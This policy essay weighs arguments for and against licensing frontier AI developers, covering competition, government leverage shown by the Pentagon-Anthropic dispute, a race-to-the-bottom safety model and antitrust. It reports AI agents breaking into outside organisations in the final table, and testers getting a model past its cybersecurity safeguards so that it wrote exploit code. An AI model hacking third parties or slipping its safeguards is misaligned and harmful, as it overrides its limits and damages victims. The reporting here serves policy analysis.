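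Exemptions also have drawbacks. Americans for Prosperity's *Congress should not create Sam Altman's regulatory moat for AI*, a 2023 article from a group that campaigns against regulation, argues that a start-up would have no reason to grow past the size at which the duties begin. This seems implausible for a company spending $10 billion, but a company deciding whether to pay for its first $100 million training run might well stay below the threshold. A size exemption also mainly helps companies too small to threaten the leaders soon, since the challenger most likely to overtake a leader is probably too large to be exempt.

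An exemption based on sales can also harm safety. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) discusses a bill by Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham that would have licensed only "dominant" platforms, defined by their number of users and sales. OpenAI was fairly obscure before it released ChatGPT, so such a test would have missed it when it mattered.

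The Cournot model treats all firms as identical, whereas an incumbent may already have a compliance department and a licence that a newcomer lacks. It leaves out non-profit developers that give their models away. It also holds demand constant, although an official licence might reassure customers and enlarge the market. That could offset some of the harm to entry, but the result isn't obvious. Corchón and Fradera's *Comparative statics in Cournot free entry equilibrium* shows that a change in demand has different effects when firms can enter freely than when their number is fixed.

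The model also doesn't imply that more firms are always better. Each new firm pays the fixed cost again and takes some of its customers from the others. In the nine-firm industries above, the combined gains of customers and firms would be highest with four firms. This slightly weakens the case against licensing based on prices, though critics concerned about political power can reply that the calculation leaves it out.

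### Delay and discretion

Waiting for a licence may cost more than applying for one. If a laboratory spends $20 million a month on salaries and computing power and waits six months for permission to release its first model, the delay would cost it $120 million, six times the cost of the paperwork in the table. Added to a fixed cost of $1 billion, the cost of the delay would cut n + 1 by more than 5 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for the paperwork. An incumbent could keep selling its previous model while it waited.

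Guha and colleagues illustrate how long official reviews can take with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which took a median of 2.8 years to review a new drug application between 1986 and 1992. By 2018 the median for standard applications was 10.1 months, but researchers suspected that the agency had saved time partly by accepting less evidence. A legal deadline would protect newcomers from a regulator's inaction, but it might also push an overworked regulator to approve models it had barely examined.

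Developers also update their models often after release, to fix faults or adapt to new conditions, and an update can introduce new risks. The regulator has to decide which updates need a new licence. If they all do, a company with a single product could spend much of its time waiting for approval. The FDA has tried approving a range of future changes to medical devices in advance, but Guha and colleagues doubt that its methods for narrow-purpose devices would transfer easily to frontier models.

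Officials would have wide discretion over who qualifies, partly because a general-purpose model has no single use to test. Car regulators know what people do with cars, so they can copy common accidents in a crash test. The criteria for an AI licence would probably be vague, and an applicant would have to persuade officials that its precautions were adequate. A company with a long record, a large legal team and staff who used to work for the regulator would be good at this. Americans for Prosperity adds that officials might refuse a licence to a chatbot whose politics they disliked. That worry is more about the state than about incumbents, but a company with friends in government would have an advantage.

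From 2013 to 2017, Tom Wheeler chaired the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which oversees more than three million licences to use radio frequencies. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), he recalls that broadcast licences originally came with expectations of fairness, competition and a diversity of voices, but the industry gradually persuaded the government to weaken or drop them. He concludes that the licences ended up protecting the businesses that held them and gave those businesses economic power, which they turned into political power.

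This is good evidence that licence conditions can erode, but weaker evidence that AI licences would create monopolies. Two stations can't broadcast on the same frequency in the same place, so the FCC has to reject some applicants even if all of them are qualified. An AI regulator could license every developer that met its standards. Written criteria, reasons for each refusal and a right of appeal would also limit favouritism, although appeals would cause delays of their own.

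### Standards and assessors

Incumbents can also benefit from the content of a standard. The economist Bruce Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), gives the example of London's weavers, who in the thirteenth century obtained a clause in Magna Carta requiring all cloth woven in the realm to match the dimensions of London cloth. Only weavers outside London had to change their looms or working habits to comply.

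Leading AI companies have the most experience testing frontier models, so legislators are likely to borrow from them. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* says that legislators who lack expertise turn to the firms they want to regulate and produce "guardrails that double as moats". Guha and colleagues note that one company's internal policy could easily become law. Anthropic had promised not to release models with a potential for catastrophic misuse, and suggested that outsiders might verify its tests at higher levels of risk. A legislature could turn that policy into a licensing scheme with very few changes. Anthropic would then already comply, while a developer that protected its models differently would have to adopt Anthropic's methods or prove that its own were as good.

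A standard can also go out of date. The forum post *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* imagines a safety researcher who has noticed something worrying about a new kind of model. Her manager wants her to concentrate on the official tests, which Congress approved before that kind of model existed. The scenario is fictional, so it only illustrates how an outdated standard could harm safety as well as competition.

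Wheeler's remedy is to regulate effects. The FCC limits the radio signals a talking doll can give off, to prevent interference, but leaves the doll's design to the toymaker. An AI standard could likewise limit how much a model may help someone make a weapon and let developers choose how to stay within that limit. This would be fairer to newcomers, if anyone could measure the effect reliably. Until someone can, a regulator has to rely partly on procedures, and the ones it knows about will mostly be those of the leading companies.

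The shortage of qualified assessors adds to cost and delay. A large company can keep an assessor on retainer, while a smaller one waits for a free slot. Under the FRONTIER Act, this would hurt start-ups less than critics suggest, because only the largest developers need a licensed assessor. But the next tier down still needs an outside auditor every year and might have to compete for the same experts. If Congress lowered the tier thresholds without training more assessors, the shortage could keep out safe firms.

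Public funding would help with part of this. If the government paid for assessments, small developers wouldn't have to pay the fee, and officials could order the queue by risk instead of by who pays most. Assessors would also be more independent. Guha and colleagues describe auditors as more independent when they take no payment from the company, as with public inspections. But funding alone wouldn't create more experts, and Guha and colleagues doubt that the government could hire and keep enough of them, because AI companies want the same people.

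### Rules that an open-weight release cannot meet

Some licence conditions would exclude open-weight developers altogether. If a licence required the developer to monitor for misuse, correct faults for every user or withdraw the model on request, the developer could not comply for copies already downloaded, however much it spent. Companies that sell access to closed models would lose a free competitor, and start-ups that build on open models would lose their cheapest source of models.

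Critics say this would damage safety too. Guha and colleagues argue that licensing may make it harder for users to expose harms, and they point to cybersecurity, where openness has helped people find and fix flaws. *Preliminary Thoughts on AI Safety Regulation* (2024), an AI researcher's blog post, credits open-source work with most recent progress in AI safety and wants regulation to favour newcomers over incumbents. The claim about progress is only the researcher's impression. (Jeremy Howard, who develops open-source AI software, has a further objection, that restricting release leaves full access to a privileged few.)

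Supporters of licensing can reply that the difference in treatment isn't arbitrary, because it matters a great deal whether a developer can withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. Legislators could also avoid excluding all open-weight models by requiring tests before release, including tests of what happens when users remove the safeguards, and by dropping any condition that depends on controlling the model after release. Open-weight developers could then get a licence for any model that passed. Those whose models failed would still lose out to closed competitors, but because the tests had found a danger, not because of their business model.

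### Whether exclusion would buy safety

Preventing a catastrophe might justify even a large loss of competition, but critics doubt that licensing would prevent one. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, point out that malicious developers can ignore a licensing law. A government could look for these developers by monitoring data centres, but as training became cheaper, it would have to monitor more data centres and get more countries to cooperate. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that licensing would "at most, buy a few years of time".

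Their evidence is that the cost of training an image classifier to a given standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $1 million in about eight and a half years. They also estimate that Falcon, one of the best open models of 2023, cost less than $1 million to train on 384 Nvidia A100 chips for 60 days. At the rental prices they quote, this would have cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million, so their estimate assumes a price near the bottom of the range.

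Falcon is a better example of how older capabilities spread than of how hard the frontier is to police. Even at full rated speed, its chips would have performed about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a hundredth of 10²⁶, so a threshold of that size would not have applied to it. The estimate of a few years is also a weaker objection than it seems. That might be enough time to develop vaccines or better safeguards against a particular misuse, though governments might waste it.

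Narayanan and Kapoor expect the concentration itself to create risks. If thousands of applications use the same model, an attacker who finds one weakness can exploit it in all of them. If many employers use the same model to screen job applications, one error can lead all of them to reject the same candidate. They call this reliance on one model monoculture. Licensing would worsen monoculture only if it reduced the number of models that application developers use, and many applications don't need a frontier model.

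Wheeler makes a similar case about enforcement. He once shut down a pirate radio station that consisted of a laptop and a transmitter hidden in a Brooklyn attic, and he expects pirate AI to be just as easy to set up with free open models. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, he also says licensing would entrench the leading companies. These two complaints are in some tension, because if unlicensed models are everywhere and nearly as good, the licensed companies won't have much of a monopoly. Both can be true only if unlicensed models are good enough to do harm but not good enough to compete for most customers, or if honest companies obey the law and criminals don't. The second possibility is realistic if a dangerous model is cheap to train or free to download, but much less so while building one costs hundreds of millions of dollars and requires a large data centre.

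Guha and colleagues, most of them lawyers and computer scientists at Stanford, raise a more basic doubt about whether AI models are the right thing to license. They call it a mismatch when a rule wouldn't reduce the harm it is aimed at, and a value conflict when it would undermine other public goals, such as competition. They suspect that licensing AI models to prevent biological weapons would be a mismatch. They found that Wikipedia offered much the same pointers as the chatbots in a widely reported 2023 study, and they suggest that controls on laboratories and raw materials might work better. That comparison is weak evidence about later, more capable models. Even so, a country that licensed AI developers and ignored laboratories would reduce competition without closing the easier route to a biological weapon.

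Zhang (2024) goes further in *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition*, calling licensing unnecessary and even "toxic" to competition. But Zhang is discussing risks such as misinformation and bias, which people can often correct by consulting another source. Consulting another source doesn't undo the harm if a chatbot has helped somebody make a pathogen.

None of these critics wants to leave AI entirely to the market. Wheeler says Altman's 2023 proposal was "two-thirds of the right idea". He would drop the licence but keep the new agency and the standards, which would apply to everyone who offers AI.

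### When the advocate stands to gain

Much of the suspicion of licensing arises because AI companies have asked for it. Americans for Prosperity said it was easy for Altman to support licences when OpenAI was already established and had billions of dollars behind it.

Yandle's article explains how such support can coexist with a sincere movement. Baptists campaign for laws that close bars on Sundays because they think drinking is wrong. Bootleggers want the same laws because they sell illegal alcohol when the bars are shut. The Baptists give the laws a respectable public justification. Yandle thought such coalitions were most successful when they addressed a widespread public concern. In the AI version, the Baptists are the people who fear a catastrophe and have no money at stake, and the bootleggers are companies that would welcome fewer competitors.

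Some companies would profit from licensing, but that doesn't show that people who support it for safety reasons are wrong about the danger of frontier AI. Those companies have a reason to support licensing whether or not the danger is real, so their support is weak evidence either way. Judging the danger requires evidence from tests and incidents, and the views of people with no financial stake in licensing.

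A company's self-interest is a good reason to read the details of its proposal. Yandle found that regulators like simple, uniform rules because these are easy to enforce and leave fewer decisions to get wrong. In the Cournot model, uniform rules also burden small firms the most. A company that sincerely feared a catastrophe should be willing to accept a high threshold, public funding for assessments, and tests that rivals can pass with methods other than its own, as long as these changes didn't let dangerous models through. If it opposed all of them without giving a safety reason, that would be fairly good evidence that it wanted the barrier to entry.

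## The argument that licensing lets governments control AI

Some critics worry more about the officials who would issue AI licences than about the companies that would hold them. An official who can refuse, delay, revoke or attach conditions to a licence can put a developer out of business, so the developer has a strong reason to please that official, even without a written demand. It might have to stop criticising the government, change how its chatbot answers political questions, or give the security services special access to its models. Officials could also use licensing to favour a friendlier rival.

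The worry that governments will use licensing for control is much older than AI. English printers needed official approval for their books until 1695, and American judges' distrust of licences for speech stems partly from that system. A licence condition restricting a popular chatbot's answers could affect hundreds of millions of people at once. Governments also want frontier AI for surveillance and war, so they have more reason to seek control over its makers than over people in licensed trades such as hairdressing.

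### Registration as content control in China

China has the largest working example. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public, but not to research or to models that a company uses only internally. A provider whose service could influence public opinion, as nearly any general chatbot could, must carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

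The provider of a large language model files a safety self-assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. A technical standard from February 2024 lists 31 risks to test for. Some, such as discrimination and breaches of privacy, would be familiar anywhere. But the first group is content that violates "core socialist values", including content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or damages the country's image.

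The standard requires developers to have at least 10,000 blocked keywords and 2,000 test questions, and the model must give acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of a sample of 1,000. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it ought to refuse, but no more than 5 per cent of a separate set it ought to answer. This second set includes questions about China's political system and history, so a developer can't pass by making the model avoid politics altogether.

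Officials test the models too. In *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (2024), the Financial Times quoted an employee of a Hangzhou company whose model failed the first time for reasons that weren't very clear. The company asked its peers what to change, and the whole process took months. This is formally registration, but providers can't launch until officials are satisfied, so it works as approval regulation.

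The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024 and 346 by the end of March 2025. One company can register several services, and the figures don't show how many firms gave up or never applied. Still, political control of content seems compatible with a fairly crowded market, in which start-ups such as DeepSeek compete with giants such as Alibaba. China also keeps out foreign services such as ChatGPT, which probably helps domestic firms. China's system is close to the earlier hypothetical in which one minister holds power over twenty competing developers.

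A US law with China's content rules would almost certainly violate the First Amendment. So China's example shows what officials can do with registration when the law lets them judge political content, but not that every licensing system will be used that way.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US government has put heavy pressure on AI companies without any licensing law. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes the best-documented case, which involves Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. The Department of War, as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, had used special versions of Claude since March 2025 under a policy that banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn, the department demanded permission for "all lawful uses".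 Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave the company three days to drop the restrictions. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without them. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the second that the department needed it.

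Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. The department then issued formal designations under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism, denied it a fair process and gone beyond the statute. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, an under secretary, dated three days after the public announcements. By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The day after the designation, Michael had also emailed Anthropic's chief executive to say that they were "very close" to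 agreeing a contract, even though the government was treating the company as a suspected saboteur.

On 25 September the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one, so the Pentagon can still remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors using it in Pentagon work. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the administration opposed it on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major panel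 rulings that favoured the executive.

Nobody in this dispute denies that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers, and an army has good reason not to want software that refuses orders. Critics object to the penalties that went beyond declining to buy. Hegseth's announcement would have made a company that supplied the army with boots choose between selling to the army and doing business with Anthropic.

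### Why Claude Fable 5 went offline

In June 2026 the government went further and required a licence for access to particular models. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and the more capable Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, according to The Edge Singapore, the Commerce Department sent it a private letter requiring US permission before any foreign national anywhere could use either model. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the requirement covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic couldn't reliably check every user's nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

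The two sides disagree about how serious the problem was. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026) traces the order to Amazon researchers who found a way past some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. The model then identified software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code to exploit one. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* gives a more alarming account, in which Amazon and five other testers unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic denied that the technique unlocked those abilities and said other models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities.

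Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Fable 5 came back the next day with a new filter that, by Anthropic's own figures, blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of test cases. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. OpenAI, meanwhile, released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers because the government had asked it to.

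This looks more like safety regulation than political punishment, since officials acted on a specific technical report and relented after a specific fix. The procedure is more worrying than the motive, because without a published test, no developer could know what would have satisfied the department. If Anthropic is right about the other models, they would have failed a published standard too. The government was also in litigation with Anthropic in two courts at the time, so even a well-founded order was bound to look suspicious.

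### The levers and the legal checks on them

The vague criteria that would favour well-connected applicants would also let officials choose whom to punish. The two courts split largely because the two statutes are worded differently. The statute before Judge Lin covers an "adversary" who might sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system, which suggests hostile intent. The one before the D.C. Circuit covers "any person" who might "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority there held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, however good the motive. By that reasoning, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the government could designate a software company merely because it can cut off customers who don't pay. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was about subversion and deception.

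A licence reserved for developers who are "responsible", or whose work is "in the national interest", would create the same problem. The main constitutional check is that officials may not have unlimited discretion over permits for expression. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that gave a mayor no real standards for deciding where newspapers could put their vending machines. That precedent would help a frontier developer only if courts treated releasing a model as expression, and they haven't settled whether it is.

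Secrecy makes a bad decision harder to challenge. Anthropic saw the internal documents behind its designation only after it sued. The court's power to demand the record mattered a great deal because the record contained so little. But this check works only for companies that can afford to sue. In national security cases, the government can also sometimes show classified evidence to the judge alone, which leaves the company to rebut claims it can't read.

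In an emergency, officials can act first and hear objections later. The D.C. Circuit accepted this in Anthropic's case, holding that the government could provide a process after the exclusion because it had a legitimate need to move quickly. Judge Lin, considering the parallel designation, saw no evidence of urgency. The best protection is probably an expiry date, which the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would have and Anthropic's exclusion does not.

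Officials can use procurement to influence developers without regulating them. Trump's July 2025 executive order requires agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Many people would support that aim, but officials have to decide which answers are neutral. The government can't legally use contracts to punish protected speech, but a developer challenging a decision has to prove why officials acted. Judge Lin saw retaliation in officials' public complaints about Anthropic's "arrogance", while the D.C. Circuit saw an ordinary contract dispute, noting that the Pentagon had kept working with Anthropic through years of public advocacy. If two courts can draw opposite conclusions from such a public quarrel, a licence refused without public comment would be very hard to challenge as retaliation.

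A developer that declines to sell to the government, as Anthropic in effect did, would still need a licence to serve its other customers if the law required one.

Even when a company can go to court, the ruling may come too late. Judge Lin ruled exactly six months after the announcements, and the D.C. Circuit had refused in April to suspend the designation during the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference with the military in wartime. Anthropic survived, and the court later noted that its reported valuation had passed $900 billion, but a start-up with one large customer might not have lasted six months.

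Export controls are even harder to challenge. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from the judicial review that applies to most agency decisions, although a company can still bring a constitutional claim. The Fable 5 letter took a model away from every customer in the world. If it rested on that law, as such letters normally do, it was also the order with the weakest legal check.

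All these checks protect a company that officials have treated badly, but they do much less about favours, because a company that gets a licence won't sue and its rivals may never learn why it got one. In an example involving export licences for AI chips, Lau and colleagues describe how the administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is close to Trump. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 chips, including some from Nvidia's rival AMD. This wasn't simply a favour to one firm, then, but outsiders can't easily tell how much the lobbying mattered.

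### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Officials can also influence companies through voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026 Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Under the accord, the companies are to monitor their own models' capabilities, assess the risks and let outsiders review them. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* notes that the accord appears to have no legal force.

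Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, which reports to him and his chief of staff. Its tasks include coordinating federal AI efforts and handling the government's dealings with AI companies. He did not give a timetable or say what authority the force would have. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. The other members are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office; and Emil Michael, whose memo justified Anthropic's exclusion.

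A group like this doesn't need powers of its own, because its members already have some. Ferguson's agency can investigate companies, and Michael's department can stop buying from them. A developer that receives an informal request from the Force has no criteria to check it against and no decision to appeal. So far there is no public evidence that the Force has misused this position, and it may do little more than hold meetings.

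Trump's influence over Nvidia is more concrete. Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November, and five days later the board said it did not intend to bring him back. Lau and colleagues report that Trump and Vice President JD Vance then pressed the directors to reinstate him, which they did by 23 November. Few licensing laws would let a president choose who runs a company.

### Whether a licensing law would restrain officials

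Defenders of licensing can point out that all this happened without a licence for AI developers. The choice in the United States is therefore between formal and informal government power, and the formal kind may be safer. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency normally has to give a licence holder written notice and a chance to comply before revoking the licence, with exceptions for wilful breaches and threats to public safety. A good AI statute could add published tests and a quick appeal. Anthropic would have been better off in June with those protections than with a private letter.

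They can also reply that private power needs a check, and that a general shouldn't have to phone a software company in a crisis. Hegseth complained that unelected executives wanted a veto over military operations. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say in operations beyond its usage limits. Michael, however, recalled its executives saying that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception, though he may have misremembered the meeting.

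One company's refusal also gives the public little protection. Within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon with AI. A law against mass surveillance would bind every supplier and the Pentagon too. Senator Elizabeth Warren made a broader case for regulation after questioning Huang in December. WPXI quoted her that month as saying his actions showed "exactly why he cannot be trusted". Executives answer mainly to shareholders, and voters can't remove them.

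These are good reasons to prefer law to informal pressure, but a licensing law would not by itself remove that pressure. Unless Congress also limited the older powers, a president could still use procurement, export controls and private phone calls, in addition to the licence. A licensing law would therefore have to limit those powers too, as the FRONTIER Act would for emergency orders, and it would have to limit the use of export controls to prevent another Fable 5 letter.

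The licence would also give the government more power over developers than most of the tools it replaced. Anthropic could still sell to almost everyone else after the Pentagon excluded it, but revoking a developer's only licence would end its business. That is a reason to make revocation difficult, perhaps by requiring a court order except in a short emergency, and to keep licensing decisions away from officials who also buy AI for the military.

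Publishing criteria helps only if the criteria are acceptable. China's standard is public and has exact pass marks, which probably makes compliance easier than guessing the requirements would, but developers there still have to train their models not to undermine the state.

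## The argument that fewer developers are easier to oversee

Critics of licensing say its main drawback is that it would leave only a small number of frontier developers. Some people who worry about catastrophes see this as partly a benefit, as Altman did when he told the Senate in 2023 that the authorities would have fewer developers to watch. Having fewer developers could make AI safer in four ways. Inspectors would have fewer sites and training runs to check, an agreement would need fewer parties, each developer would feel less pressure to cut safety work, and thieves would have fewer places to steal a model from. Some of these benefits may occur without the others. For example, two bitter rivals are easy to inspect but may still cut safety work to get ahead of each other.

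### Inspection, agreements and theft

The argument that fewer developers are easier to inspect depends on a shortage of qualified inspectors. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) assumes that regulators have limited expertise and access to information. It recommends starting with broad principles, such as that models should be safe and secure, and watching closely how each developer applies them. Such close supervision takes a lot of officials' time for each company. An agency with 30 good inspectors could assign ten to each of three developers, enough to learn how each company trains and tests its models, but only one to each of 30 developers.

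Ball (2025) argues similarly in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that because a small number of firms build frontier systems, their work is "relatively legible to the law" without a large, quick expansion of the state. He proposes private certifiers overseen by government and treats the small number of firms as a reason to start with the frontier, but he doesn't call for fewer developers. He also expects a capability that is expensive today to cost about a tenth as much within roughly a year, so watching a few companies gives officials an early look at a dangerous capability but not lasting control of it.

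Agreements become harder to verify as the number of parties grows. Suppose developers agree to stop training at a certain level of capability but don't trust any outsider to check. Each pair then needs its own inspection arrangement, so n developers need n(n − 1)/2 arrangements. Three developers need 3, and ten need 45.

A trusted inspector would need only one arrangement with each developer, so 3 arrangements for 3 developers and 10 for 10. The number of pairs therefore matters most where the parties won't accept a common inspector, as might happen between American and Chinese companies, and much less within a country that has a competent regulator.

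Similar arithmetic applies to theft. If each developer independently had a 5 per cent chance per year of having its best model stolen (an invented figure), the chance of at least one theft would be 14 per cent with three developers and 40 per cent with ten. Spies with three targets could put more effort into each, but each developer would have to become about three times as likely to lose its model before the advantage disappeared. Three rich companies could probably also afford better security than ten poorer ones. A bigger weakness in the argument is that thieves steal from data centres and employees, so if two developers merged but kept every copy of their models where it was, thieves would have almost as many places to try.

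### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a well-known mathematical version of the argument about pressure to cut safety work. In its model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Precautions therefore slow a team down, and a less capable team can win by taking fewer of them. When µ is high, capability matters much more than anything a team can gain by skimping on safety.

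The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins. If e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, because the AI works with probability s and its success is worth e more to the team that built it. The expected gain is therefore εse/µ. The cost is a greater chance of causing a disaster, but only if the team wins, which happens one time in n, so the expected cost is ε/n. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which gives

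s = µ/(en),

or complete safety if µ is at least en. The risk of disaster is 1 − s. More teams make the race more dangerous because each one bears the cost of its own recklessness less often, while the gain from cutting corners stays the same.

If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level s = x/(1 + e(n − 1)), up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take more risks. If all capabilities are public, the leader chooses s = Δ/e, again up to 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team. With a narrow lead, it has to cut precautions to stop the second team from overtaking it.

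The table gives the risk of disaster from these formulas for an enmity of 0.5.

| Importance of capability | What teams know | 2 teams | 5 teams | 10 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (µ = 1) | Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| Low (µ = 1) | Only their own | 56% | 72% | 83% |
| Low (µ = 1) | Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 82% |
| High (µ = 6) | Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| High (µ = 6) | Only their own | 2.1% | 0.5% | 3.8% |
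| High (µ = 6) | Everyone's | 8.1% | 18.7% | 32.8% |

Adding teams doesn't raise the risk in two situations. If no team knows any capabilities, including its own, and µ is still at least en with the added teams, every team chooses complete safety. If teams know only their own capability and µ is high, only weak teams take risks, and a larger field makes a weak winner less likely. This is why the risk in the fifth row falls between two and five teams, but it rises again by ten because with enough rivals even fairly strong teams start to skimp on safety. When all capabilities are public, another team always raises the risk, since it tends to reduce the leader's advantage.

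In the model, teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability. If this holds in practice, a law that made developers publish their capability test results could intensify a race, while a confidential report to a regulator would not. Publishing safety practices doesn't raise the same concern, because it doesn't reveal who is ahead.

In the case with no information, the risk depends only on the level of enmity multiplied by the number of teams, so halving the enmity helps as much as halving the number of teams. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, agreeing on common aims and merging projects, which could reduce both enmity and the number of teams.

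The model has no regulator and no customers who might prefer a reliable product. The race happens once, so nobody can learn from a small accident. Only the winner can cause a disaster, whereas in practice any developer can have an accident with an AI system that is still in testing, so the model understates the advantage of having few developers. On the other hand, its results cover only the chance of a disaster and leave out harm from a winner that abuses its power. Nobody has measured µ or e for real companies, so the percentages are useful for comparing situations but not for forecasting.

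### What antitrust law allows

Even if only three developers have to agree, their agreement could break antitrust law. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. But they normally condemn some kinds outright, including agreements between competitors to restrict output. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that a joint promise to pause development could count as one of these.

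Felstead considers four versions of a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023, in which developers pause when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities. If each company decides on its own to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If the companies sign a contract to pause together, a court might well condemn the contract outright. If they all hire the same auditor and promise to pause when anyone's model fails, they have a better argument that a court should apply the rule of reason, although one company's failed test would still restrict another company's output. If a law requires the pause, obeying it doesn't violate antitrust law.

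This is a good argument for involving the government, because a regulator could impose a joint pause that companies can't safely arrange by contract.

Sharing test methods and warnings is less risky, and Felstead thinks courts would probably uphold most of it. Companies may still hesitate, because private plaintiffs can sue for three times their losses. In December 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. New guidelines could reassure developers but wouldn't stop private lawsuits or bind a later administration.

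Congress could give firmer protection. A 1993 law already requires courts to judge contracts for joint research under the rule of reason, and it limits damages to actual losses for ventures that notify the government. The law doesn't cover agreements that restrict the supply of a product, so Felstead suggests an exception for safety pauses that are transparent, temporary and open to review. As models for protecting warnings, he cites a 2015 law that exempts companies from antitrust law when they share information about cyber threats, and a draft by the Law Reform Institute that would do the same for frontier AI risks. Such an exemption would allow a developer to warn its rivals about a dangerous fault, but wouldn't require it to.

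An exemption would also harm competition. Three companies that can easily agree on a pause can also easily agree to keep prices high, and a pause might protect whichever company is ahead. Having officials decide when a pause starts and ends would be safer, but it would give them some of the power that critics of government control fear.

### The incidents of summer 2026

The July break-in at Hugging Face was the first of several accidents to become public. The others happened at companies that had been testing their models' ability to hack.

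| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face noticed the attack; OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July | Attack on 16 July, OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| Anthropic's models break into three organisations | From April | Anthropic, in a review that it began on 23 July | 30 July |
| Google's model breaks into three companies | May | Irregular, an outside testing firm, which told Google in late July | 18 September |

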